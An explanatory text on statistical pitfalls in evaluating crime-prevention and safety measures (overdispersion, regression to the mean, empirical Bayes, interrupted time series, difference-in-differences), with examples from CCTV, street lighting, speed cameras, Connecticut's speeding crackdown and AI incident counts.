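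Gill and Spriggs acknowledge that the shortage of suitable comparison areas made their study weaker than they had planned. Alexandrie treats this as a recognised weakness of CCTV research and quotes a similar complaint from Welsh and Farrington. Some of the studies they reviewed gave too little detail to show whether the areas with and without cameras were comparable.

Apart from Hawkeye, the results cluster around 1, as Gill and Spriggs say one would expect if cameras had no effect. But most of the individual results are too imprecise to rule out a useful effect. On the Northern estate, for example, the interval ran from 0.78 to 1.90, so the cameras could have nearly halved crime or accompanied a rise of more than a quarter.

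The residents' surveys show how much crime in two areas can diverge for reasons unrelated to cameras. On the Westcap estate, the number of crimes that residents reported to interviewers fell by 36 per cent while it rose by 19 per cent in the comparison area, a relative effect of 1.85. On the Southcap estate the relative effect was 0.44, meaning that crime more than doubled relative to the comparison area. Both results were highly statistically significant even after Farrington and colleagues doubled the usual variance. Few people would believe that cameras doubled the number of victims. More likely, the areas changed for other reasons, or a few people suffered much repeated harassment, which made up a large part of what the surveys counted.

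### The dispute over the variance formula

Gill and Spriggs did not adjust for overdispersion when they analysed separate types of crime. The variance in their data was 1.4 times the mean, and they judged that ratio close enough to 1. In the worked example, adjusting for even a ratio of 1.4 lowers the bottom of the interval to 0.99.

The statistician Paul Marchant had criticized the use of the same formula in research on street lighting two years earlier. Farrington and Welsh, who also wrote the main reviews of CCTV, combined 13 lighting studies for the Home Office in 2002 and concluded that better lighting reduces crime. In written evidence to a House of Commons committee in April 2003, Marchant argued that their method treated crimes as independent events and so made the results look far more certain than they were.

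Marchant's main example was Bristol, where one area got brighter street lights between July 1987 and March 1989 and another kept its old ones. Farrington and Welsh compared the first year of data with the last and found a relative effect of about 1.35. By the usual formula, this was 6.6 standard errors from no effect, which would happen by chance less than one time in a billion. For this calculation to be right, the half-yearly crime counts in each area should have fluctuated by 20 to 40, but they fluctuated by about 100.

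Marchant (2006), in *Crime Reduction*, plots those counts. They range from 630 to 846 in the comparison area and from 1,160 to 1,517 in the area with new lights, with a variance in both of roughly ten times the mean. Some of that variation may be a trend rather than noise. But if chance alone makes the yearly counts vary this much, the result falls from 6.6 standard errors to about 2.1, and the probability of such a result without any real effect rises from one in a billion to about one in 27. Marchant adds that the estimated effect would have been half as large if the reviewers had used the year just before the new lights instead of the first year on record. Shaftoe, who carried out the original Bristol study, had seen no benefit from the lighting.

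Counts fluctuate this much because one prolific offender can commit dozens of crimes and the same people can be victims repeatedly. Marchant's *Failing To Measure Any Effect Of Increased Lighting On Crime* compares counting crimes to testing a cold remedy by counting sneezes. If six patients sneeze 66 times between them, the doctor still has evidence about only six patients.

Farrington and Welsh accepted that the variance was larger than they had assumed, but replied that the formula also contained an error in the other direction. Largely the same offenders and victims are present in both years, so a place with a high count before will tend to have a high count after. That makes the change from one year to the next steadier than the formula implies. Their corrected version was:

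variance = φ × [1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d − 2r(1/√(ab) + 1/√(cd))]

Here φ is the ratio of variance to mean, and r is the correlation between a household's experience of crime before and after. When the counts do not change much, the corrected variance is close to the usual variance multiplied by φ(1 − r). With a φ of 2 and an r of 0.5, the two corrections would cancel out, and the original interval would be about right. Farrington and Welsh took a φ of 3.6 from a household survey in Dudley, applied it to all 13 studies and still found a significant reduction overall.

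Marchant replied that most of the 13 studies used police counts for whole areas, so there were no households to follow from one year to the next and r had no clear meaning. Marchant also objected that the Dudley figure left out the tendency for crime against neighbouring households to rise and fall together. Allowing for this means multiplying the variance by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, where n is the number of households in the sample and ρ is the correlation between them. With 400 households, a ρ of only 0.01 makes the variance about five times as large.

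They also disagreed about Bristol. Farrington and Welsh fitted a regression in which both areas shared the same upward trend, and found a significant effect of lighting (p = 0.011). Marchant tried three other reasonable models, and p was 0.063 without the trend, 0.118 with a separate trend for each area, and 0.224 with the comparison area's count as a predictor. All four p-values are far larger than one in a billion, and nine half-years of data are too few to show which model is right.

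### How large is the overdispersion?

The usual formula is clearly too optimistic, but researchers disagree about how much. Farrington and Welsh also estimated overdispersion from the comparison areas in the lighting studies and reported an average of 2.07. With one count before and one after, the variance divided by the mean is (c − d)² ÷ (c + d), which is 20² ÷ 780, or about 0.5, in the worked example. A single value is weak evidence, because two counts can be almost equal by luck. The 13 values ranged from 0.008 in Stoke-on-Trent to 58 in Atlanta.

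Farrington and Welsh averaged the 13 ratios with a geometric mean, which multiplies them together and takes the 13th root, so a few places whose two counts happened to be nearly equal pull the result towards zero. The ordinary mean is 15. Marchant correctly shows, with theory and a simulation, that the ordinary mean recovers the true ratio. With two counts per place, the geometric mean tends to be about 0.28 of the true ratio, so even a value of 2.07 suggests true overdispersion of around 7. Marchant also checked burglary counts from more than 110 areas over successive years and found a ratio of about 10.

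In their 2007 re-analysis of the English CCTV schemes, Farrington and colleagues conceded that nobody knew how much crime in small areas varies from year to year. They instead measured how much it varied from month to month and multiplied by 12. On average, this doubled the variance of the relative effect. The table shows the worked example under each estimate of overdispersion, without adjusting for correlation between the years.

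| Variance ÷ mean | Where the figure comes from | 95% interval for the relative effect of 1.27 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The usual formula | 1.03 to 1.56 |
| 1.4 | Gill and Spriggs, English CCTV schemes | 0.99 to 1.61 |
| 2 | Farrington and colleagues, month-to-month variation in the same schemes | 0.95 to 1.69 |
| 3.6 | Farrington and Welsh's reply, households in Dudley | 0.86 to 1.87 |
| 10 | Marchant, yearly burglary counts | 0.66 to 2.42 |
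| 15 | Marchant, comparison areas in the lighting studies | 0.57 to 2.80 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Monthly figures include seasonal swings, which is why Farrington and colleagues call their own estimate too high. But variation between months of the same year misses slower changes. If a prolific burglar leaves prison in January, every month of that year may have more burglaries than any month of the year before, and the variation within each year will not show it. Marchant's yearly figures include such changes, but they also include changes that affect all areas, such as the general fall in burglary over the years the burglary data cover, which a comparison area cancels out. The right figure for a well-matched pair of areas is therefore probably between 2 and 15, and it will differ from place to place.

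Marchant showed that the usual formula can make an uncertain result look nearly certain. With an allowance of 4.4, which Farrington and Welsh adopted, the number of lighting studies with a significant benefit drops from six to two, although the combined result remains significant. Marchant did not show that lighting has no effect on crime, and says so. Farrington and Welsh were right that correlation between the two years narrows the interval, but their figures do not show that it does so enough to support the original results.

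Both sides also faced questions about their interests, although these don't affect whether the calculations are correct. A lighting company had funded some of Farrington's earlier research, and a lighting trade magazine pointed out that Marchant was an astronomer.

Farrington and colleagues also found that overdispersion grows with the size of the count. For a count of N crimes, the variance divided by the mean was about 0.0008N + 1.2. Dividing by N gives the variance as a share of the count squared, 0.0008 + 1.2/N, and only the second term shrinks as N grows. With four counts (before and after in each area), the standard error of the logarithm therefore cannot fall below about 0.057, the square root of 4 × 0.0008. If that pattern holds, a study of one treated area and one comparison area would need more areas or more periods, not just more crimes, to reliably detect an effect smaller than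 about 10 per cent.

Later statistical work has made the correction routine. Wilson (2022), in *The Relative Incident Rate Ratio Effect Size for Count-Based Impact Evaluations*, points out that "odds ratio", Farrington and Welsh's first name for the relative effect, is wrong for these data. A true odds ratio compares, for example, patients cured and not cured under two treatments, but crimes before and after a measure are not alternative outcomes for a single group. Wilson also rejects Cohen's d, which expresses a difference in standard deviations. Braga and Weisburd (2020) note that several other scholars had criticised its use in studies of areas.

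Wilson recommends the relative incident rate ratio, which uses the same four counts, together with a quasi-Poisson model. This model leaves the estimate unchanged but multiplies its variance by an overdispersion factor calculated from the data. An evaluator with only one yearly total before and after in each area has almost no data for calculating that factor, so it is worth asking the police for monthly or weekly counts. It is also worth checking which area's change is the numerator of the ratio. In Wheeler's version of Wilson's measure, it is the treated area's, so a value below 1 means that crime fell more where the measure was introduced.

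In *To Determine if Changing to White Light Street Lamps Reduces Crime*, Marchant and Norman (2025) followed 107 areas of Leeds week by week for almost nine years while the city replaced nearly 80,000 street lamps. Their model allowed for overdispersion. The council had expected night-time crime to fall by 20 per cent. After adjusting for daytime crime, Marchant and Norman estimated a 2 per cent rise, with an interval from a 3 per cent fall to a 7 per cent rise. With this much data, the estimate was precise enough to rule out a reduction close to the one the council had expected. The study does not settle the older argument about brighter lighting, because Leeds mostly swapped orange lamps for white ones, while the earlier studies that recorded the change in brightness had increased the lighting between two and seven times.

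## Estimating how far incidents would have fallen anyway

Regression to the mean biases an estimate in the measure's favour, whereas overdispersion only makes it less certain. Road safety researchers have a method for estimating the size of that bias. They needed one because highway authorities put speed cameras on roads where people have recently crashed.

The number of incidents at a place in a year depends on its usual rate and on luck. Imagine 100 identical car parks, each with a usual rate of 10 thefts a year. In a typical year, about eight of them will have 15 thefts or more by chance, and those eight will average about 16. Suppose the council puts cameras in those eight and the cameras have no effect. The next year, the eight will average about 10 thefts, a fall of 38 per cent, because the council chose car parks that had just been unlucky and were no more likely than the others to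 be unlucky again.

Real car parks also differ in their usual rates, so one with 20 thefts is probably worse than average, but it has probably had bad luck too. Its usual rate could be 15 and this a bad year, or 25 and this a good year. If most car parks have about 10 thefts, a usual rate of 15 is much more common than one of 25, so a bad year is the more likely explanation. TransportXtra's *If we want safer roads we need higher standards in casualty data analysis* gives an example from golf. The ten players leading the Open after two rounds are skilful but have also been lucky, and they typically take about four more strokes per round in the last two rounds.

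### Why an ordinary comparison area does not help

A comparison area without a recent spike does not correct the error, as the example of the two towns showed. Suppose the council compares its eight car parks with eight others that had about 10 thefts and will have about 10 again the next year. The relative effect would be (16 × 10) ÷ (10 × 10) = 1.6, so cameras that have no effect would seem to have prevented more than a third of thefts.

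Marchant shows the same thing with real burglary counts from 124 areas, split into those with above-average and below-average burglary rates in one period and followed into the next. Burglaries fell by an average of 71 in the high group and rose by 6 in the low group. An evaluator who had tested a measure in the high group, using the low group as the comparison, would have credited it with preventing 77 burglaries per area. Marchant attributes the whole drop to regression to the mean, but some of it may have had other causes, since burglary was falling generally and the police may have concentrated on the worst areas. A general fall would not explain why burglaries rose in the low group, though.

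Choosing a comparison area with the same count as the treated one helps only if the two are the same kind of place. A village car park with 16 thefts has probably had a much unluckier year than a city-centre car park with 16, so thefts in the village will fall further. If the council put useless cameras in the city-centre car park and used the village one for comparison, the cameras would seem to have increased theft.

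### The empirical Bayes correction

Road safety researchers estimate what a site's count would have been without treatment by combining its own record with the average for similar sites. They call the method empirical Bayes. "Bayes" refers to updating a prior expectation with new evidence, and "empirical" means that the prior expectation comes from data. The formula is:

expected count = w × average of similar sites + (1 − w) × the site's own count

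The weight w is the share of the differences between sites that comes from luck. Suppose similar sites average 10 incidents a year, and their true rates have a variance of 20. If incidents follow a Poisson distribution, luck adds a variance equal to the mean, which is 10. The counts therefore have a total variance of 30, of which luck contributes a third:

w = mean ÷ (mean + variance of true rates) = 1 ÷ (1 + variance of true rates ÷ mean) = 1 ÷ (1 + 20 ÷ 10) = 1/3

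On average, then, a third of a site's excess over the group average is luck and will disappear. If the group average is 10 and nobody does anything, we would expect a site that had 20 incidents to have 1/3 × 10 + 2/3 × 20 = 16.7 the next year. If the authority installs a camera and the count falls to 12, the reduction is 40 per cent measured from 20, but 28 per cent measured from 16.7.

The two thirds in this example is also the correlation between the sites' counts in one year and the next, as long as their true rates stay the same. Marchant uses the correlation between years to explain regression to the mean. There would be no regression if the correlation were perfect, and if it were zero, the best forecast for any site would be the group average, however bad its last year had been.

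The formula also shows why Marchant, in *Shining a light on evidence-based policy*, calls the problem particularly severe in small areas. Dividing each site into ten equal parts reduces the mean to 1, but it reduces the variance of the true rates by a factor of 100, to 0.2. That raises w from 0.33 to 0.83, so chance accounts for most of a small area's excess.

Even with the corrected figure, it is hard to tell whether a camera worked at a single site. If the true rates follow a gamma distribution, a common assumption in this kind of work, the next count would typically differ from 16.7 by about 5 in either direction, so a count of 12 would be unremarkable even without a camera. Across 50 such sites, the random variation mostly averages out, and a 28 per cent reduction would be about six standard errors from zero.

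### What the correction requires

An evaluator needs a reference group of similar sites to calculate both the average and w. To get the variance of the sites' true rates, the evaluator subtracts the mean of their counts from the variance of those counts. In the example, this is 30 − 10 = 20.

This subtraction assumes that luck follows a Poisson distribution, but the dispute over the variance formula showed that crime counts usually vary more than that. If luck contributed 20 of the 30 instead of 10, w would be two thirds and the expected count would be 13.3. The fall to 12 would be a reduction of only 10 per cent. With several years of counts from each site, an evaluator can measure how much they fluctuate instead of assuming a figure.

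Several years of data also give a better estimate of the treated site's usual rate. Suppose the site with 20 incidents had only 10 in each of the two years before, for a total of 40 over three years. For three-year totals, the group mean is 30 and the variance of the true totals is 180, so w is 1/7. The expected total is then 38.6, or 12.9 a year. A fall to 12 is a reduction of 7 per cent from that rate. This calculation treats the last year's rise as luck, so it would badly understate the camera's effect if the rise had a lasting cause.

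The correction also depends on the choice of reference group. If the site is in a city centre where similar sites average 16, but the evaluator uses a citywide average of 10, the correction will be too large. With w still at a third, the correct expected count would be 18.7 and the true reduction 36 per cent.

Evaluators can also avoid the problem by excluding from the baseline the years whose counts led the authority to choose the site. Luck in earlier years did not affect the choice, so the choice does not bias those years' counts. But it is difficult to find out which years the authority looked at. A correction for speed cameras by the transport researcher Richard Allsop depends on knowing this "site selection period". Allsop first advised people who did not know the period to assume it was the last three calendar years before the camera, but he revised the advice after other researchers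 commented, according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*.

### How much of the fall was due to speed cameras

The British rules for choosing camera sites made regression to the mean very likely. The 2004 guidelines required new sites to have had at least eight injury accidents per kilometre in the previous three years and at least four fatal or serious ones. In *Costing lives or saving lives*, Mountain, Hirst and Maher (2004) separated the cameras' effect from the fall in accidents that would have happened anyway. They studied 62 fixed cameras on roads with a 30 mph limit, using records of almost 2,000 accidents from the three years before each camera was installed and an average of 2.3 years after.

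They estimated the average for similar sites with a statistical model that predicts accidents from a road's type, length, traffic and number of junctions. The model was based on data from 1980 to 1991, and roads had become safer since, so they reduced its predictions by 2 per cent for each year that had passed. For a camera that began operating in January 2001, this meant multiplying the prediction by 0.76. Without this step, they would have overestimated how many accidents to expect without cameras, and so overestimated the cameras' effect. They then used national accident totals to adjust for the general trend.

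The table shows their results for accidents within 500 metres of the cameras, as percentages of the number before. The figures for trend and regression to the mean follow from their other results by subtraction.

| | All injury accidents | Fatal and serious accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Observed change | −26 | −34 |
| Due to the cameras | −25 | −11 |
| Due to the national trend | +4 | −5 |
| Due to regression to the mean | −5 | −18 |

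For fatal and serious accidents, regression to the mean accounts for more than half of the fall and the cameras for about a third. For all injury accidents, the cameras account for nearly the whole fall, because a slight upward trend almost cancelled out regression to the mean. In both columns, 5 points of the cameras' effect came from drivers switching to other roads, where they may have had accidents instead.

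Serious accidents probably show more regression because they are rarer. The sites averaged 15.9 injury accidents per kilometre over three years, of which only 2.7 were fatal or serious. Mountain and colleagues write the weight as w = 1 ÷ (1 + μ/K), where μ is the predicted number of accidents and K is larger when sites are more alike. This is the same formula as before, since the variance of the true rates is μ²/K. For one common type of road, K is 1.9, so w is 0.16 for a site with 10 predicted accidents and 0.49 for a site with 2. K may differ for serious accidents, but chance will still affect small counts more.

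The estimate for serious accidents is also very uncertain, with a 95 per cent interval from a 26 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase. The cameras may therefore have prevented many serious accidents or none. Mountain and colleagues suggest the effect was small because their sites had relatively few serious accidents to begin with, too few on average to meet the 2004 guidelines.

Other studies that corrected for both trend and regression to the mean also found that speed cameras work. Mountain and colleagues cite a 1997 study by Elvik of 64 cameras in Norway, which found 20 per cent fewer injury accidents, and one of 42 cameras in Cambridgeshire, which found 31 per cent fewer. The British government's three-year evaluation, which corrected only for the long-term trend, found larger effects, 33 per cent fewer injury accidents and 40 per cent fewer people killed or seriously injured.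 The four-year evaluation applied the empirical Bayes method only to a small group of sites that may not have been typical, according to TransportXtra.

Publishers of official statistics were slow to adopt the correction. Transport Scotland acknowledged that its annual bulletins on more than 400 camera sites did not reliably estimate the cameras' effect, because they made no allowance for trend or regression to the mean. More recently, Newcastle University's *Road Safety Enforcement review* (2025) found some evidence of regression to the mean in collision records for 50 mobile camera sites in North Yorkshire and York.

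### Regression to the mean in the CCTV studies

Farrington and colleagues did not formally test for regression to the mean in their 2007 analysis of the English CCTV schemes. They guarded against it mainly by using comparison areas with similar crime problems, where these existed. Gill and Spriggs, in the original evaluation, had also plotted crime over time, partly to spot regression to the mean. They aimed to cover two years before the cameras and two years after, but managed this for only eight of the 14 systems.

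A graph can show a large spike, such as the one in City Outskirts, where crime had returned to its earlier level by the time the system was fully working. Farrington and colleagues suggest that the camera poles may have deterred offenders before anyone switched the cameras on, but regression to the mean would produce the same graph. The graph does not show how much of the fall would have happened anyway, and the scheme's relative effect of 1.45 includes no correction for this.

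Regression to the mean was probably a smaller problem in the English schemes than in the speed camera studies. Farrington and colleagues say that areas applied for cameras because the Home Office was offering money, not because an analysis of local crime had suggested them. Crime then rose in seven of the 13 areas, which would be surprising if councils had mostly chosen places where crime was at a peak. But some areas may have applied after a bad year. Gill and Spriggs found that applicants had sometimes distorted their crime statistics to support a bid, and a council making a bid has good reason to emphasise its worst figures.

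Regression to the mean makes cameras look more effective, so it cannot explain why most of the schemes showed no clear benefit. It is a more serious worry for the few apparent successes. In Hawkeye, the most successful scheme, 57 railway car parks went from an average of 14 crimes each to fewer than 4. Luck alone is very unlikely to explain this, because car parks that normally had about 4 crimes each would have had to average more than three times that number in the same year.

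Luck could still explain part of the fall. Gill and Spriggs divided the car parks by level of risk and found that the benefits exceeded the costs in high-risk car parks, while low-risk ones benefited little. Effective cameras would produce this pattern, because high-risk car parks have more crime to prevent, but so would regression to the mean if the risk levels partly reflected recent crime counts.

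Marchant argues that Farrington and Welsh's check for regression in their street lighting research was too weak. They looked for it in police crime rates by grouping areas into bands, which Marchant says hides the effect, especially in large police areas where one year's crime rate closely predicts the next. The objection is sound, because w is small in large areas. Little regression across a whole police area is therefore weak evidence that there is little on a few streets with new lamps.

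Marchant also points out that crime in the lighting studies fell as much by day as by night, although street lamps are off during the day. Farrington and Welsh suggested that new lamps increase residents' pride in their area, which could reduce crime at any hour. Marchant thinks regression is more likely, with crime unusually high both day and night before returning to normal. Regression is the simpler explanation, but the daytime figures cannot rule out an effect of increased pride. To estimate how much of the fall was regression, a researcher would need several years of crime counts from many similar areas without new lamps.

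### Do AI incident counts fall back on their own?

The best available evidence is the monthly series of self-driving incidents that Abraham and colleagues took from the AI Incident Database. The monthly counts vary much like those of the identical car parks. They average 0.62 with a variance of 0.75, only slightly above the 0.62 expected from a Poisson process. Of the 128 months, 57 per cent have no incidents, and none has more than four.

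If the rate had been constant at 0.62 incidents a month, chance alone would have produced about three months with three or more incidents. A regulator who acted after one of those months would, on average, have seen the next month's count fall by about 80 per cent even if the action had no effect.

Abraham and colleagues also fitted a forecasting model to the series. It can be written in the same form as the empirical Bayes formula, with the previous forecast in place of the average of similar sites:

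next forecast = 0.954 × previous forecast + 0.046 × latest count

The model gives the latest month less than 5 per cent of the weight, so a sudden rise has almost no effect on its forecasts. The count for February 2025, adjusted for incidents not yet reported, was four, but the model's forecast for each of the following twelve months was 0.8.

Abraham and colleagues describe "crisis-recovery cycles", in which incidents rose sharply around the fatal crashes of 2016 and 2018 and returned to normal within 6 to 12 months. They take the recoveries as a sign that companies respond to regulators, lawsuits and bad publicity. Uber, for example, suspended testing within nine days of the 2018 death. The suspension took Uber's cars off the road, but spikes in the monthly count fade almost at once, so the total would probably have returned to normal anyway.

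Their 17 before-and-after tests fit this explanation, because a series driven mostly by luck would give similar results. None of the tests was statistically significant. Of the eight events they expected to reduce incidents, three were followed by a fall, four by a rise and one by little change. Of the nine they expected to increase incidents, four were followed by a fall.

The series is too sparse to show that safety measures had no effect. If a measure halved the rate from 0.62 to 0.31 a month, an evaluator would need about three years of data both before and after the measure for even a fifty-fifty chance of a significant result. Because the series is so noisy, a forecasting model can also classify a lasting change as random variation. Most of the lasting shifts in the DMV's collision reports did not show up in the press-based series. The quick return to normal may be in the number of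 crashes journalists write about rather than the number that happen.

Some AI harms stay high after they rise. Abraham and colleagues also analysed 296 deepfake incidents between March 2017 and September 2025, adjusting for media attention and the availability of deepfake software. They found that the level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed up for the remaining 43 months. Their estimate of availability is rough, because it relies on how many users had bookmarked the software on the code-sharing site GitHub. But raw incident counts also surged in 2023 after years near zero. An evaluator who assumed that deepfake incidents would soon return to their old level would set the expected count too low, and could mistake a useful safety measure for a failure.

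### One system and no reference group

A chatbot company usually has one main product and no group of similar systems from which to calculate an average or w. Suppose it knows that a normal month has 10 dangerous answers. It finds 20 in one month, changes the product and finds 12 the next month, with the same number of conversations. If the rise to 20 was entirely real and would have lasted, w is 0 and the change reduced dangerous answers by 40 per cent. If the rise was entirely due to chance, w is 1 and the company should have expected 10, so 12 is an increase of 20 per cent. Without an estimate of w, the company can't tell whether the change helped.

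The company's own earlier months can serve as a reference group, as they do in the forecasting model, but only if the product has stayed much the same. A chatbot that has gone through three versions in a year may have had a different usual incident rate for each. Other companies' products would be closer to a true reference group, but few companies publish both their incident counts and how much their products are used.

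Some companies can build a reference group from parts of their own business. A robotaxi company operating in 20 cities can treat each city as a site, and a chatbot company can do the same with languages or types of harm. But tracking many parts at once makes it easier to be misled by chance. If a company tracks 50 types of harm that each average 10 incidents a month, at least one will reach 18 by chance in about half of all months. A company that always works on the type with the highest count, which is how the council chose its car parks, will sometimes pick a type whose count was high only by chance.

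The company can also use its records to measure the resulting error, by looking up earlier months in which the count for a type of harm reached about 18 and nobody changed anything. If the count fell back to 11 on average, 11 is the number to compare with the count after a fix.

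## Checking the trend before the measure

In 1955, 324 people died on Connecticut's roads, the most in any year of that decade. On 23 December, Governor Abraham Ribicoff announced that drivers convicted of speeding would lose their licences for 30 days, and for longer for repeat offences. He also threatened not to reappoint judges who were lax about it. Licence suspensions for speeding rose from 231 in the first half of 1955 to 5,398 in the first half of 1956. In 1956, 284 people died, 12 per cent fewer than the year before, and Ribicoff called the programme "definitely worthwhile".

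The fall looks less impressive in a longer series. *The Connecticut Crackdown on Speeding* (Campbell and Ross, 1968) plots deaths from 1951 to 1959. The fall of 40 was the largest in those years, but only slightly larger than the falls in 1952, 1954 and 1958. The rise just before it was more than twice as large, so fewer than 244 people must have died in 1954. Even with the crackdown, at least 40 more people died in 1956 than in 1954. If deaths follow a Poisson distribution, the difference between the 1955 and 1956 totals has a standard error of about 25 (the square root of 324 + 284), so a fall of 40 is not statistically significant. Allowing for overdispersion, and for the fact that Ribicoff acted after a record year, would weaken the evidence further.

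Campbell and Ross then compared Connecticut with four neighbouring states. Deaths per head fell in all five states in 1956, and they fell more in Rhode Island, which had no crackdown, than in Connecticut. An evaluator who looked only at that year would probably have called the crackdown useless. But over the next three years Rhode Island's death rate rose while Connecticut's kept falling, and the gap between Connecticut and the four states combined grew every year. Regression to the mean can explain why deaths fell after a peak, but not why the gap was still growing in 1959. Something else, such as better road design, could have made Connecticut's roads safer in those years, and Campbell and Ross concluded that they had no unequivocal proof either way.

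A companion paper, Glass's *Analysis of Data on the Connecticut Speeding Crackdown as a Time-Series Quasi-Experiment* (1968), compared monthly deaths per 100 million miles driven in the same five states, using 60 months before the crackdown and 48 after it. In Connecticut this rate fell from December to January in six winters out of eight, so a measure introduced at Christmas would usually seem to work at once. After removing the seasonal pattern, Glass estimated that the rate fell by 0.15 in Connecticut and rose by an average of 0.26 in the other states. The difference of 0.41 had a p-value of 0.065 on a one-sided test for a reduction, or about 0.13 on the more usual two-sided test. More than half of the difference came from the rise in the other states, especially Massachusetts.

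### Projecting the earlier trend forward

Campbell and Ross called their design an interrupted time series. It projects the earlier level and trend forward and compares them with what followed the measure. Researchers now usually do this with a regression:

incidents in period t = β₀ + β₁t + β₂D + β₃D(t − T) + error

Here T is the period in which the measure starts, and D is 0 before T and 1 from T onwards. β₀ is the level at the start of the series, β₁ is the trend before the measure, β₂ is the change in level at T, and β₃ is the change in trend afterwards.

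Suppose car thefts in a town start at 20 a month and rise by 0.5 every month. After two years the trend has reached 32, and the council switches on its cameras. Thefts drop to 27 at once and then rise by only 0.25 a month, so β₂ is −5 and β₃ is −0.25. A year later the old trend would have reached 38, but the town has 30 thefts a month, so the estimated effect has grown from 5 fewer thefts a month to 8 fewer.

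In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Generalized Causal Inference*, Shadish, Cook and Campbell (2002) rank this design among the strongest available without random assignment. It is much weaker when few data points precede the measure. Campbell and Ross had only five years of data from before the crackdown, so their test required a t-statistic of 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 or so. Speeding's share of all traffic violations dropped visibly after the crackdown, but the t-statistic for the drop was only 2.66.

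With a short series, the spike that prompted the measure can also tilt the whole trend line. The town in the first example had 200 thefts in each of four years and 300 in the fifth. A straight line fitted to those five counts rises by 20 a year and predicts 280 for the sixth. If the spike passes and the cameras prevent 10 per cent of the usual 200 thefts, the town will have 180, and the cameras will seem to have cut theft by 36 per cent. If there would have been 400 thefts without cameras, the same 10 per cent reduction will leave 360, and the cameras will seem to have raised theft by 29 per cent. When the spike passes, the average of the five years is a better prediction than the trend line.

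Monthly data provide more points, but usually less extra information than the number of points suggests. The same offenders, weather and police staffing carry over from month to month, so neighbouring months tend to resemble each other. Statisticians call this autocorrelation, and Campbell and Ross warn that it produces too many significant results in ordinary tests. If each month's deviation from the trend has a correlation of 0.5 with the next month's, and the correlation halves with each further month, the variance of an average over many months is (1 + 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 3 times what it would be if the months were independent. Three years of monthly counts then contain about as much information as 12 independent months.

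More data will not separate a measure's effect from that of something else that happened on the same date. Reforms often bring new record-keeping, for example. Campbell and Ross mention that recorded suicides in Prussia jumped by 20 per cent between 1882 and 1883, when the national civil service took over the records from local police. *Shock and awe or incentive-compatible harm reduction?*, a study of cigarette sales in Canada, added the United States as a comparison because a regression on Canadian sales alone could not separate the effect of graphic health warnings from that of any other shock at the time. Shadish and colleagues describe the same precaution in research on new driving laws in San Diego and Arizona. Road deaths changed there around the time of the laws, but did not change comparably in El Paso, Texas, where the law stayed the same.

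### Comparing two trends

Adding a comparison group turns the design into a difference-in-differences. The result has two parts:

estimate = effect of the measure + (change in the treated group without the measure − change in the comparison group)

If the trends are parallel, the bracketed term is zero. The two groups may still have very different levels of crime, because subtraction removes any constant gap between them.

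When researchers have data for many periods, they usually calculate the gap between the groups in each period and compare it with the gap in the last period before the measure. Economists call this an event study. If the trends were parallel, the gap should stay roughly constant until the measure starts. If the measure works, the gap should change afterwards, and plotting the gap over time shows whether the effect fades or grows.

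### When a spike triggers the measure

For measures adopted after incidents, the most likely violation of parallel trends is a temporary shock that hits only the treated group. The resulting bias has a simple formula. Suppose a chatbot company usually finds 10 dangerous answers of a certain kind each month. A shock of size s raises the count to 10 + s, and the company responds by adding a safeguard. Without the safeguard, a fraction r of the shock would have persisted into the next month, and the count would have been 10 + rs. With it, the count is 10 + rs + e, where e is the safeguard's true effect and is negative if the safeguard works. The count for a similar comparison product stays at its usual level throughout.

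estimate = (10 + rs + e) − (10 + s) − 0 = e + (r − 1)s

The estimate is therefore off by (r − 1)s. If the shock added s = 8 dangerous answers and a share r = 0.3 of them would have persisted, the bias is (0.3 − 1) × 8 = −5.6, because 5.6 of the 8 extra answers would have disappeared without the safeguard. Any change that affects both products equally cancels out. The table assumes that the safeguard always prevents two dangerous answers a month.

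| Fraction of the shock that persists (r) | Next month without the safeguard | Next month with it | Estimated effect | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 8 | −10 | −8 |
| 0.3 | 12.4 | 10.4 | −7.6 | −5.6 |
| 1 | 18 | 16 | −2 | 0 |
| 1.5 | 22 | 20 | +2 | +4 |

When r is above 1, the cause of the spike is still growing, and a useful safeguard seems harmful. If the shock is entirely due to luck, r is 0 and the estimate is five times too large. In the empirical Bayes correction, r equals 1 − w, the share of an excess that is not due to luck.

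A company can estimate r from earlier spikes that it did nothing about. In the earlier example, where the count fell back from 18 to 11, r was about 1/8. Glass's model of road deaths has a similar fraction, estimated at only about 0.01 for Connecticut. If the bad December of 1955 prompted the crackdown, almost all of that month's excess would probably have disappeared by January. A year-long rise may have had more lasting causes, so the same fraction need not apply to 1955 as a whole.

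If the baseline is the month of the spike, waiting longer increases the bias as the shock fades. If 30 per cent of the remaining shock persists each month, the bias grows from −5.6 in the first month to −7.8 in the third. Measured from the usual level of 10, the bias is rs instead, which starts at +2.4 and shrinks to +0.2. Leaving the spike out of the baseline therefore works well for shocks that fade but badly for those that last.

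A company that doesn't know r can estimate the safeguard's effect from both the spike and the usual level. In the second row of the table, these estimates are −7.6 and +0.4, respectively. Apart from chance, the true effect must lie between them if r is between 0 and 1. This range is as wide as the spike is high, so after a large spike the company can learn little about a modest safeguard's effect.

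Labour economists call this problem Ashenfelter's dip. In the 1970s Orley Ashenfelter noticed that people who enrolled in American job-training programmes had typically earned less than usual shortly before. Many had enrolled because they had lost a job or some of their hours. Suppose someone who usually earns $20,000 earns $15,000 in the year before training, and 30 per cent of that loss would persist without training. Their earnings would rise by $3,500 anyway, and a comparison with steadily employed workers would count that recovery as an effect of the course. If their trade was disappearing, though, their earnings could barely recover or even keep falling without training, and the same comparison could be fair or make a good course look bad.

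Sometimes a second variable can show what happened to the hidden cause. Freyaldenhoven, Hansen and Shapiro (2019), in *Pre-Event Trends in the Panel Event-Study Design*, propose using a variable that responds to the cause but not to the measure. For example, if a gang's arrival raised both car theft and house burglary, burglary figures could show whether the gang was still active after the council put cameras in the car parks. This works only if the cameras don't affect burglary. They would affect it if they led to the gang's arrest or made the gang switch from cars to houses.

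### Why passing a test for earlier trends proves little

Researchers usually check the parallel trends assumption by testing whether the gap between the groups was already changing before the measure. If they find no statistically significant change, they treat the assumption as plausible. But the data may just be too noisy to show a change.

Suppose two areas each have about 400 crimes a year, and crime in the treated area is falling by 10 per cent a year relative to the other. Even with pure Poisson variation, the standard error of one year's relative change is about 10 per cent, so a test on the two years before the cameras would miss this trend more than four times out of five. If the trend continued, cameras with no effect would seem to cut crime by about 10 per cent.

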